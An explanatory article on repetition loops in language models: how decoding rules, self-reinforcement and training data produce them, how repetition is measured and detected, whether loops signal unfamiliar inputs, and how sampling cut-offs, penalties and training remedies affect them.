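# Repetition loops in language models as a sign of failure

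## What is a repetition loop?

A repetition loop occurs when a language model produces the same word, phrase, sentence or step over and over without being asked to. It usually continues until the output reaches a length limit. Speech recognisers and programs that read scanned pages can fail in the same way, since many of them also generate their output one piece at a time. Because loops are easy to see, they might serve as a warning that an input is unlike the model's training data. Judging that idea requires understanding how these models generate text, what their failures look like, how researchers measure repetition, and what "unlike the model's training data" could mean.

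### How a language model writes

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A separate rule picks one token, say "all". The program appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next token, giving "the" 0.77. Researchers call such a model autoregressive because whatever it writes becomes part of its input, so a mistake at step 50 remains in the input at every later step.

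Text generation stops when the decoding rule picks a special end-of-sequence token or when the output reaches the operator's limit on the number of tokens. In a typical loop, the rule never picks the end-of-sequence token, so generation continues until it reaches the limit.

Loops depend heavily on the rule that picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same input always yields the same output. Jurafsky and Martin describe its output as generic and often quite repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "all", with a probability of 0.44, would come up about 44 times in 100. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a line of length 1 cut into pieces, one per token, each as long as the token's probability. A random point on the line selects the token whose piece it lands on.

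Temperature is a setting that changes the lengths of the pieces. The model first computes a raw score $u_i$ for each token, and the program turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. In the textbook's example the four scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At $\tau = 1$ the token "all" has its 0.44. At 0.5 it rises to 0.59 and at 0.1 to 0.95, which is nearly greedy decoding. At $\tau = 10$ it falls to 0.27, close to the 0.25 of an even draw among four.

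Most deployed systems sample, but laboratory studies of loops often use greedy decoding to make failures reproducible. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *LoopGuard* for their benchmark of prompts that provoke loops. Loop rates from such studies therefore do not apply directly to chat services.

### What failing output looks like

The examples below are invented, but each has counterparts in real output.

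| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| One token repeated | The soup needs salt, pepper, pepper, pepper, pepper, pepper … |
| A sentence repeated | The bridge closed in March. Engineers are checking the cables. Engineers are checking the cables. Engineers are … |
| A soft loop | 14. Loire 15. Meuse 16. Meuse 17. Meuse 18. Meuse … |
| A reasoning step repeated | So x is 7. But wait, that breaks the second condition. Let me start again. So x is 7. But wait … |
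| Incoherent text without repetition | The bridge closed in marble, so the committee of Tuesdays poured its verb across the invoice … |

In a soft loop, the wording varies or the format advances, but the content stays the same. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked the smallest model in Google's open Gemma 4 family to list the 88 constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly correct, but the remaining 41 were all Volans, with the numbering intact to the end. The paper uses "soft loop" only for lists like this, and "doom looping" for when a model spends thousands of tokens revisiting one uncertain fact in new phrasings. Both are soft loops under the wider definition used here.

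In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) separate two kinds of loop in reasoning: statement loops, in which a model repeats the same sentences, and numerical loops, in which digits cycle. In the statement loops they examined, the model repeated the same content in different words before it began to repeat the wording. The onset of a loop, its first token, is therefore not clear-cut, because someone who compares strings of characters will place it later than someone who compares meanings.

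Incoherent text is a different failure, and sampling can produce it without any repetition. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* calculates that if the tokens that make no sense in context have a combined probability of 3% at each step, the chance of drawing at least one of them over 500 tokens is $1 - 0.97^{500}$, which is practically 1. Everything after the bad token then has to continue from it. A repetition penalty, which is meant to prevent loops by lowering the probability of tokens already used, can also make text incoherent. When Lazaridis and colleagues raised the penalty to 1.30 on another Gemma 4 model, 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task ran to the length limit, and the code got steadily worse. The model had begun to produce commands that don't exist, apparently because the penalty had made the correct ones too improbable to use again. An output can therefore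 reach the length limit without looping.

The literature often calls all of this "degeneration" but does not agree on what the term covers. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on reading scanned documents, uses it for repetitive or generic text and for models stuck in loops. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) also includes nonsensical and incoherent output. A published rate of degeneration may therefore include failures that are not loops.

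Some tasks also call for repetition. Song lyrics have choruses, tables have columns of zeros, and a speaker may really say "no" six times. The decimal expansion of 1/7 is 0.142857142857…, with the same six digits repeating forever. Duan and colleagues use long division as one of their tasks for provoking numerical loops, so a repeating cycle of digits may be a malfunction or the right answer, and checking the arithmetic is the only way to tell.

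### Measuring repetition

The most direct measure counts repeated n-grams, an n-gram being a run of n consecutive tokens. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, define

$$\text{seq-rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

The score is 0 when no n-gram occurs twice and climbs towards 1 as the text repeats.

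Take a healthy sentence of ten words, counting each word as a token: "the train to the coast left before the storm arrived". A text of ten words contains seven 4-grams, beginning with "the train to the" and "train to the coast" and ending with "before the storm arrived". All seven differ, so seq-rep-4 is 1 − 7/7 = 0. Now take ten words of a loop: "the train is late the train is late the train". The seven 4-grams are:

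1. the train is late
2. train is late the
3. is late the train
4. late the train is
5. the train is late
6. train is late the
7. is late the train

A ten-word passage that repeats the same four words in a loop contains seven overlapping four-word sequences, or 4-grams. The last three repeat the first three, so only four are different, and seq-rep-4, the share of 4-grams that repeat earlier ones, is 1 − 4/7, or 0.43. If the loop continues to 100 words, there are 97 4-grams but still only four different ones, and the score rises to 0.96.

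Welleck and colleagues gave a language model of the time the first 50 words of passages from Wikipedia and had it continue each one for 100 more words using greedy decoding. The average seq-rep-4 was 0.44, against 0.006 for the human originals. The model was small and trained only on Wikipedia, so that gap is out of date, but the examples still show how the measure behaves. A continuation stuck on the single word "Portuguese" scored 0.74. Another repeatedly said that a basketball player was named to much the same team, each time on a different date. It scored only 0.28 because the changing dates broke up the repeated runs.

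Seq-rep-n can fail to detect a loop in a numbered list. In "15 Meuse 16 Meuse 17 Meuse", if each number counts as one token and punctuation is ignored, no pair of neighbouring tokens recurs, so seq-rep-n is 0 for every n above 1, however long the list goes on.

The type-token ratio is simpler still:

$$\text{TTR} = \frac{\text{number of different tokens}}{\text{total number of tokens}}$$

The healthy sentence above uses "the" three times, so it has eight different words out of ten and a ratio of 0.8. The looping one has four out of ten, or 0.4. (The ratio is 1 minus seq-rep-1.) The ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because writers reuse words and new ones appear more and more slowly. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) finds that in large collections of ordinary text it falls as a power of the length. A low value in a long document may therefore mean only that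 the document is long. The usual remedy is to compute the ratio over blocks of fixed size.

The compression ratio leaves the search for repetition to a file compressor such as gzip, which replaces a repeated stretch with a short pointer back to its earlier copy. Looping text therefore shrinks a great deal. Papers define the ratio in opposite directions:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{original size}}{\text{compressed size}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{CR} = \frac{\text{compressed size}}{\text{original size}}$$

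*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) uses the left-hand formula, where a high value means repetition. Xu and colleagues use the right-hand one, where a low value does, so a reader needs to know which formula produced a figure to interpret it. Text length also affects the score. A set of news articles averaging 452 words scored 2.6 on the left-hand formula, and human-written summaries of about 52 words scored 2.3, though neither set contained a loop.

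All three measures produce a number, and a detector reports a loop when that number crosses a set threshold. None of the measures distinguishes deliberate repetition, such as a song's chorus, from a malfunction.

### What counts as an unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, input is of a kind that was absent from the model's training data or rare in it. This idea is fairly precise for a small classifier with a known training set. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) distinguishes two ways in which a new input might not come from the same distribution as the training examples. In a semantic shift, the new text belongs to a category absent from the training data. In a background shift, the categories stay the same but the setting changes, as when a classifier trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones is used on book reviews.

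When a model is trained on much of the internet, almost everything people write resembles something in its training data, so *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs blurry. *OODBench* (2026) says that if unfamiliar inputs are defined as those from categories missing from the training data, the definition cannot even be checked for models that handle images as well as text. Part of the difficulty is that companies choose what to disclose about their training data, and even those that publish a model's weights usually keep the data to themselves, as Barolo (2026) points out in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers outside the field. There are exceptions, such as the OLMo models, whose makers released the three trillion tokens behind the first generation. For most models, outsiders can therefore only make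 an informed guess about whether an input is unfamiliar.

Applying the word "kind" in the definition also takes judgement. Almost any prompt of a few sentences is new as an exact string, so if new wording were enough, nearly every prompt would be unfamiliar. A prompt can be unfamiliar only in its facts, like a question in plain English about last week's election, or only in its language, like a question about Napoleon in a rarely written dialect. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) lists a change of language and highly specialised jargon as cases in which a language model's performance can drop abruptly.

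Researchers can better judge whether an input is unfamiliar to a model if they control its training data. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on simple machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors, then gave it stories with errors added. Misspelt words are unfamiliar to that model. They also added typing errors to exam questions for Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger Meta model trained on web text. With errors in only 5% of the words, its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. They call these questions out-of-distribution too, which is harder to accept because the web is full of misspellings. A familiar kind of input can evidently still make a model do worse, so a repetition loop on a difficult input is weak evidence that the input was unlike the training data.

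### From an alarm to a cause

A monitor is a program that watches a model's outputs, or its internal activity, and raises an alarm when it finds signs of failure. Four terms describe how well it does, and an audit by Lazaridis and colleagues supplies real numbers for them. They had people judge 81 outputs without knowing what an automatic loop detector had decided. The ratios they report imply these counts:

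| | Loop | No loop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 36 | 5 | 41 |
| No alarm | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 44 | 37 | 81 |

The detection rate is the share of failing outputs that set off an alarm, here 36 of 44, or 82%. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy outputs that set off an alarm, here 5 of 37, or 14%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 36 of 41, or 88%. The base rate is the share of all monitored outputs that fail, which in this sample was 44 of 81, or 54%.

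Loops made up 54% of the sample, a much larger share than in ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose it to include plenty of both looping and non-looping outputs. Precision depends heavily on that share. Suppose the same detector, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, was run on 10,000 outputs of which 1% were loops. It would catch about 82 of the 100 loops and raise about 1,340 false alarms on the other 9,900 outputs, so its precision would be about 6%. Its false-alarm rate may well be lower on everyday traffic than in a hand-picked sample, but the same arithmetic applies to any monitor of a rare failure.

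To use loops as a sign of unfamiliar input, one must infer first that a detector's alarm marks a real loop, and then that the loop indicates unfamiliar input. The first inference depends on what share of alarms are real loops, which depends partly on how a loop is defined. On the same 400 outputs from another model, the detector of Lazaridis and colleagues raised 74 alarms, and one built by Liquid AI raised 181.

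The second inference is from the loop to the input, and it depends on what share of loops began with an unfamiliar input. That share must be compared with the share of unfamiliar inputs in the traffic as a whole. If 30% of all inputs are unfamiliar and 30% of the inputs behind loops are too, a loop is no evidence of where its input came from. An experimenter who feeds a model unfamiliar text and counts the failures is measuring something else, the share of unfamiliar inputs that lead to loops. Even if every unfamiliar input caused a loop, most loops could still have ordinary causes, because ordinary inputs are so much more numerous.

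Errors in the two steps compound. If 88% of alarms marked real loops, and half of those loops had the suspected cause, an unfamiliar input, only 44% of alarms would mark a loop with that cause.

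## Why does picking the likeliest words lead to loops?

Until about 2019, researchers usually generated text by searching for a probable continuation. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. Beam search, a standard method in machine translation, keeps several partial texts, extends each by every possible token and retains the results with the highest total probability. Both methods rest on the assumption that if a model gives good text a high probability, the text with the highest probability should be very good.

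Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, showed that this assumption fails for open-ended writing. They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens each. They counted an output as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. When the prompt was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search kept repeating the name of Mexico's national university.

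| Source of the text | Repetitive outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.3 |
| Nucleus sampling (explained below) | 0.36% | 13.1 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 22.7 |

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model. A value of 12 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it faced 12 equally likely tokens. Greedy text, at 1.5, is far more predictable than human writing. Holtzman and colleagues suggested that this is because people avoid stating the obvious, and they doubted that larger models trained the same way would solve the problem. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent chat models mostly don't need anti-repetition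 measures, even under greedy decoding. Those models also had other kinds of training, so this doesn't show whether size alone would have been enough.

Welleck and colleagues blamed the training objective. It teaches a model to give a high probability to the next token of a human text, but puts little weight on which token ranks first. The model also never practises continuing its own output, where small errors build up. Their model leaned towards repetition even before a loop began. When they gave it passages written by people, the token it ranked first had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next token.

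Even a perfect model would show part of that gap. Suppose "the" is the right next word 30% of the time and hundreds of rarer words share the other 70%. Picking the likeliest word gives "the" every time, and "the" nearly always appears in the last 128 words.

### Each repetition makes the next more likely

A model gets stuck in a loop because its preference for familiar words grows as it repeats them. A constant preference would not have this effect. Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase became more probable each time it recurred. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even randomly sampled ones.

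Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this self-reinforcement in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, fed it sentences that were each repeated up to 100 times, and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. For instance, they would compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

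Let $p_{n,l}$ be the probability of the sentence's $l$-th token when $n$ copies already stand before it, and let $L$ be the sentence's length. They tracked three quantities:

- the average token probability, $\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l} p_{n,l}$
- the rate of increased probability, which is the share of tokens with $p_{n,l} > p_{0,l}$
- the winner rate, which is the share of tokens that have gained probability in this way and are also the most probable choice at that point.

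All three measures rose with the number of copies and then levelled off. After a single earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens in each of the three sets had gained probability. The winner rate matters most for greedy decoding, because once every token of the sentence is the top choice, the model has to write the sentence again.

The probability of a repeated sentence rose faster if it was high from the start, and it reached high values after only a few copies. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, so its output is especially likely to loop. The effect was weaker for the random strings, which were the text least like the training data. This is slight evidence against treating loops as a sign of unfamiliar input, although the experiment varied the repeated text and not the prompt before it.

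More recent models behave the same way. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, repeated sentences up to 200 times on eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The odds of continuing the loop rose mostly within the first few copies. After 200 copies, the typical token's odds were about 400 to 1 in favor of continuing in Llama 3.2 3B and about 66 million to 1 in Gemma 2 9B. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, found a similar plateau in a compressed Llama model after at most ten copies. Models copy because of their training data and internal circuits, which the next section covers.

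### How the chance of escape shrinks

Within a loop the text is fixed in advance. As Chen and Wang point out, the chance that the loop survives is therefore just the product of the probabilities of the tokens along the way. Take a loop ten tokens long, and suppose that each token in cycle $n$ continues it with probability $1 - 0.1/n^2$. The formula is invented, but it has roughly the right shape, with a steep rise followed by a near-plateau. The chance of escaping during cycle $n$ is

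$$e_n = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{0.1}{n^2}\right)^{10}$$

| Cycle | Chance that each token continues the loop | Chance of escape during this cycle | Share of loops still running afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.996 | 3.9% | 22% |
| 20 | 0.99975 | 0.25% | 19% |

Most loops in this example break in the first cycle, but most of those that reach the fifth keep going. With this formula, about 18% of loops would never end, even under plain sampling with no length limit, because the chance of escape shrinks so quickly that its sum over all cycles is finite. If the chance stopped falling at cycle 20, every loop would end eventually, but those that reached that cycle would last another 400 cycles on average, or 4,000 tokens. Many outputs would reach their length limit first. In the models that Chen and Wang measured, the median chance of escape per cycle after 200 copies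 ranged from 0.016% to about 10%.

Lee and colleagues separate the risk of entering a loop from the risk of staying in it, and derive the bound

$$P(\text{loop dominates the output}) \le R \cdot \rho^{\,\ell}$$

Here $R$ is the chance of entering a loop, $\rho$ is the highest chance of staying in it for one more step, and $\ell$ is the number of steps the loop must last to dominate the output. Halving $R$ halves the bound. Lowering $\rho$ from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces the bound much more. When $\ell$ is 50, $\rho^\ell$ falls from 0.61 to 0.08.

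They also tested how much a loop depends on its first tokens. They generated 1,000 continuations with a Llama model, found where each loop began, replaced the first two tokens there with alternatives from the model's top two candidates, and generated the rest again. Under greedy decoding, the share of looping outputs fell from 26.6% to 10.8%. Under sampling, it fell from 5.9% to 0.7%, but that result is harder to interpret because a new random continuation would probably have avoided many of the loops anyway. An operator can't make this repair while the model is generating the text, because finding where a loop begins requires seeing the repetition that follows.

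### A perfect model can have a bad most-likely output

Loops can occur even when a model's probabilities are correct, so better training would not necessarily remove them. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a model has learned this exactly. Greedy decoding then writes "heads" at every toss. A run of 100 heads is the most probable sequence of 100 tosses, but its probability is only about $6.5 \times 10^{-23}$, so in practice nobody would see it. Each ordinary sequence, with about 60 heads, is less probable, but there are vastly more of them.

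Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) make a related argument about language in *MAP's not dead yet*. They call it the bad mode problem, where "mode" means the most probable value. Suppose a short sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a share $\epsilon$ of the training examples has been replaced by one of 10 bad outputs. Each good translation has probability $(1-\epsilon)/20$ and each bad output has probability $\epsilon/10$. The bad outputs are the most probable only if $\epsilon$ exceeds 1/3.

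One could write the abstract of a scientific paper well in, say, $2^{100}$ ways. Each good version then has probability $(1-\epsilon)/2^{100}$, and a bad output becomes the most likely one as soon as $\epsilon$ exceeds about $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$. If one training example in a trillion is bad, a model that has learned its data perfectly must rank a bad output first, though sampling from it would produce a bad output only once in a trillion attempts.

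A different kind of noise in the data harms sampling but not the search for the likeliest text. If every word of a 100-word story has a 10% chance of a spelling error, the most probable story has no errors, but a sampled story has ten on average, and only about one sample in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives this chance as $10^{-100}$, which is the chance of an error in every word.)

To find the most probable responses of real models, Yoshida and colleagues used an exhaustive search that discards branches early if they cannot contain the most probable response. For LLaMA-7B, a Meta model released in 2023, the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions, and many of the others repeated the prompt. For two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was empty for 16% and 7.7% of the prompts. As the argument predicts, the problem was worst for open-ended requests, since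 these have the largest number of acceptable answers.

This explains loops only in part. The most probable outputs were mostly empty or copied, and greedy decoding doesn't find the most probable whole text because it commits to one token at a time. High probability also doesn't necessarily make an output bad. When the researchers searched a translation model for the most probable output of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens, the results were nearly always fluent once the length allowed a full sentence. They don't claim that current models are free of error, but their argument does establish that a degenerate top choice is not proof that the model was badly trained or that the input was new to the model.

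### Sampling, and the candidates it throws away

The simplest remedy is to stop choosing the most likely token every time. Raising the temperature makes a loop more likely to break. In Holtzman and colleagues' tests, repetition rose steeply at temperatures below 0.9. But a higher temperature also produces more tokens that make no sense in context.

Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling, also called top-p, to keep those tokens out. The program ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and samples from that set after rescaling. In the textbook's example, the continuations of "So long and thanks for" are "all" at 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. With $p = 0.9$, the first three add up to 0.92, so the program drops "that" and rescales the others to 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues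 (2023) later proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a true probability above zero, so it could really occur there.

Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a ratio of 0.2, the cut-off in the example is 0.088, so "that" again drops out.

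These cut-offs make loops rarer but can make them permanent. If the token that continues the loop is the only one left after the cut, the loop cannot break at that point. Chen and Wang call this a lock and prove when it occurs:

| Rule | The loop locks at a token when |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | the token is the most probable one |
| Nucleus sampling, $p = 0.9$ | its probability is at least 0.9 |
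| Min-p, ratio 0.1 | it is more than ten times as probable as the runner-up |
| Plain sampling at any temperature above zero | never |

The predictions matched the computed outcome at all of the roughly 160,000 positions in each of four models. With nucleus sampling at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages were still locked at the end of the test, depending on the model, compared with none under plain sampling. Lowering the temperature can make loops lock more easily. At a temperature of 0.7, applied before the cut-off, a probability of about 0.82 is enough.

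Removing the cut-off helps less than this suggests. Chen and Wang asked two models for structured output such as tables, lists and JSON (a common data format), with a limit of 3,000 tokens. With the recommended settings, 59 of 360 outputs from Qwen3-4B and 54 of 360 from Llama 3.1 8B looped until the limit. Plain sampling at a temperature of 0.6 always leaves some chance of escaping a loop, but 53 and 40 outputs still looped. A tiny chance of escape makes little difference when the token limit is short. At a temperature of 1, the counts fell to 24 and 0, but the share of Llama's outputs with at least 90% of the requested items also fell, from 52.8% to 23.1%.

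### Penalties on words already used

A repetition penalty changes the scores before the program picks a token. If a token has already appeared, the usual version divides its score by a constant such as 1.15 if the score is positive, and multiplies it by that constant if the score is negative. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount instead. Both penalties stay the same however many times the token has appeared, whereas a frequency penalty grows because it subtracts an amount for each earlier occurrence.

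A loop can reinforce itself enough to overcome a penalty that doesn't grow. Chen and Wang show that subtracting 1 from the loop token's score raises the probability at which nucleus sampling is certain to lock from 0.9 to 0.961, and subtracting 3 raises it to 0.9945. Many tokens in an established loop have probabilities above both of these raised thresholds. In ten of the eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 left at least 77% of the repeated passages locked. A frequency penalty that counted repeats over the whole text eventually unlocked all of them, but one that counted only the last 64 tokens left most of them locked.

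A penalty that keeps growing also falls on words that any long text needs. Ginart and colleagues describe QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, working on a competition maths problem under a frequency penalty. The model repeated a common token until the penalty made that token unavailable, then did the same with one token after another. In Chen and Wang's tests, even a mild frequency penalty reduced the average share of requested items that Llama 3.1 8B produced from 66% to 43%.

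When Lazaridis and colleagues tested programming with a repetition penalty of 1.30, at least 20 of the 30 programs contained invented or invalid code, such as "writable!" in place of the real Rust command "writeln!". The penalty also garbled refusals, turning "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". They found no damage to the code at 1.15, and the largest Gemma 4 model wrote sound code even at 1.30. They warn that a single prompt isn't enough to show that 1.15 is safe in general.

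### Penalties on repeated sequences

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalises a token only if it would extend a passage that the text already contains. Suppose the text so far is "The bridge closed in March. Engineers are checking the cables. Engineers are checking the". The program finds that the last four words also occur earlier and that "cables" came next. It therefore lowers the score of "cables" and leaves "bridge" alone, although both words have appeared before. When the matching stretch is $n$ tokens long, the usual settings subtract

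$$0.8 \times 1.75^{\,n-2}$$

for any $n$ of at least 2. Counting words as tokens and ignoring punctuation, $n$ is 4 here and the penalty is 2.45, which divides the odds of "cables" by about 12. By the time the match is ten words long, the penalty is about 70, and the word is practically impossible.

Some sequences should recur, such as the labels in a table or the speakers' names in a dialogue. DRY therefore exempts certain "breakers" from its penalty and ends any match that reaches one. The default breakers are the line break, colon, quotation mark and asterisk.

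Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, published the first controlled test of DRY, which Weidmann had invented and several popular open-source programs already offered. Across more than 16,000 outputs from three models, they counted how often a new token extended a passage of four or more tokens that had occurred before. This happened 12.4% of the time with no remedy, 6.5% with DRY, 8.3% with the repetition penalty, 9.7% with the frequency penalty and 11.2% with the presence penalty. Random changes to the scores, made as often as DRY's, had almost no effect, so the benefit comes from matching sequences.

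Blocking repeated sequences outright did better still, at 4.3%, but it lowered Llama 3 70B's scores on tests of general knowledge and grade-school maths by more than ten percentage points. DRY left those scores essentially unchanged. However, the measure doesn't distinguish loops from legitimate repetition, and DRY also cut repetition by roughly half on prompts that called for refrains or repeated labels, even though the repetition was wanted.

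Chen and Wang found larger losses in accuracy with smaller models. On grade-school maths, DRY lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 94.4% to 91.9% and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 83.4% to 78.3%. On harder problems, their accuracy fell by 14.2 and 11.4 points. A derivation has to repeat its own expressions, and DRY starts to obstruct this after only a few tokens. In one case Qwen correctly derived $(a+5)(b+2)$ and then gave its answer as $(a+5)(a+2)$. When users asked for verbatim repetition, DRY lowered the success rate from over 90% to about 10%. The two studies differ in the size of the models, the difficulty of the problems and how much earlier text DRY checked. Checking less text recovered only part of Qwen's loss on the harder problems.

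The breakers also let some loops through. No match can cross a breaker, so a loop with few tokens between breakers never builds up a large penalty. The maximum penalty is 4.3 with at most six tokens between breakers, and 13.1 with at most eight. Chen and Wang tested this by inserting colons into repeated sentences. With a colon after every sixth token, 61% of the loops that had locked without DRY stayed locked with it. With a colon after every eighth token, 0.2% did. When they inserted semicolons, which are not breakers, none stayed locked.

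These models loop most on structured output, which is full of breakers. With the recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped on none of the prompts for prose and on 21% of those for structured output. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 7% and 16%. Requests for tables and JSON files are common, so loops like these are poor evidence that an input is unfamiliar.

To close the gap, they added a penalty that grows each time the same continuation follows the same 24 tokens, even if those tokens include breakers. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 150 loops ran to the limit with DRY alone, and none did with both penalties. The new penalty alone left one such loop and restored the lost maths accuracy, but most models then produced fewer of the requested items than they did with DRY.

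The LZ penalty of Ginart and colleagues is based on Lempel-Ziv file compressors such as gzip. At every step, it calculates how many extra bits such a compressor would need if each candidate token came next, multiplies that number by a chosen strength, and adds the result to the token's score. A token that is new to the recent text requires about $\log_2 V + 1$ bits, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, or roughly 18 bits for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. A token that lengthens a match from seven to eight adds only $\log_2 8 - \log_2 7$, or 0.19 bits. Tokens that would continue a loop therefore get almost no increase in score, while the alternatives get a large one.

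With this penalty, open reasoning models ran under greedy decoding without looping or losing ability, whereas the standard repetition and frequency penalties in some cases left loops in 4% or more of outputs. The method needs some extra computation at each step, and its designers expect it to do worse when a user wants repetition, such as the letter "a" a hundred times.

### Changing the probabilities themselves

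All these methods leave the model as it is. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced, changes it. At each step of training, the program lists the tokens $C$ that have already appeared, leaves out the correct next token $x$, and minimises

$$-\alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr) - \log p(x)$$

The first term, weighted by $\alpha$, grows as the model gives more probability to a wrong repeat. The second is the ordinary objective, which raises the probability of the correct token. Another version has the model write continuations and penalises the tokens in them that belong to repeated sequences. Human judges preferred the results to those of nucleus sampling. This shows that training can make repetition less likely, but not that the original probabilities were wrong, since an accurate model can also loop under greedy decoding.

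Xu and colleagues objected that unlikelihood training also punishes useful repeats, such as a person's name in a biography. Their alternative, DITTO, trains the model on artificially repeated sentences and teaches it to lower their probability with each repeat. Lee and colleagues compared both methods with their own, RePAIR, which contrasts a looping continuation with one that doesn't loop, starting where the loop begins. When a compressed Llama 3.1 8B continued Wikipedia passages, 7.3% of its outputs looped before any of these remedies, 5.4% after unlikelihood training, 5.3% after DITTO and 2.2% after RePAIR. On a set of instructions, unlikelihood training raised the share of looping outputs from 2.0% to 3.1%.

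A newer method from Liquid AI also trains the model to favour other tokens at the points where loops begin. Lazaridis and colleagues tried it on Qwen3.5-4B with 400 prompts. Liquid AI's own detector found loops in 181 outputs before the training and in none afterwards. The same procedure made no net difference on one of the Gemma 4 models, with 18 loops in 96 outputs both before and after. Training Qwen for longer than recommended cut its accuracy on grade-school maths from 88% to 15%. Even in the successful run, only 68 of the 181 outputs that had looped ended naturally after the training, and the other 113 still ran to the length limit. Some of those 113 may have been sound answers that were too long, but a monitor that checked only for loops would have flagged none of them.

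## What makes one model more prone to loops than another?

Two models can loop at different rates even when they continue the same kind of text under the same decoding rule. Lee and colleagues compressed two Llama models in the same way and had them continue Wikipedia passages using nucleus sampling. Loops dominated 7.3% of the outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and 1.1% of those from Llama 2 13B.

Researchers have attributed loops to repetition in the training text and to copying mechanisms inside the trained network. Both explanations can be true, since a network learns its mechanisms from its training text. They can still be tested against each other by comparing models trained on the same data. If the data alone determines how often a model loops, these models should be about equally prone to it.

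### Repetition in the training data

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, blamed language itself. In their account, too many words lead to the same next word, so a text keeps returning to that word and can go round again. They call the quantity that matters inflow:

$$\text{inflow}(w) = \sum_{v} P(w \mid v)$$

Here $P(w \mid v)$ is the probability that $w$ follows $v$, and the sum runs over every $v$ in the vocabulary. Inflow differs from frequency because a rare $v$ counts as much as a common one. If "of" follows each of 1,000 rare words half the time, those words add 500 to its inflow but hardly affect how often it appears.

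To connect inflow with loops, they simplified the model to a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. Let $B$ be the table of word-to-word probabilities and $m$ the average number of words that can follow a given word. Their measure of repetition is

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})}{m^k}$$

The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up each word's chance of leading back to itself after $2k$ steps, enough for two trips round a loop of $k$ words. Dividing by $m^k$ adjusts for the number of paths the text could take. Every word has one successor under greedy decoding, so $m$ is 1 and the sum can be infinite. Fu and colleagues proved an upper limit on $R$ that rises with inflow. Their theory also implies that discarding improbable words at a fixed temperature can make repetition worse. This is consistent with the locks Chen and Wang later measured.

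A Markov chain has no memory of earlier repetitions, however, so the hundredth repetition of a phrase is as likely as the second. The paper extends its result to real language models by treating their departures from the chain as random noise that averages zero, but self-reinforcement always makes further repetition more likely, so it wouldn't average out. The theory may explain how a text returns to a phrase, but not why it keeps repeating it.

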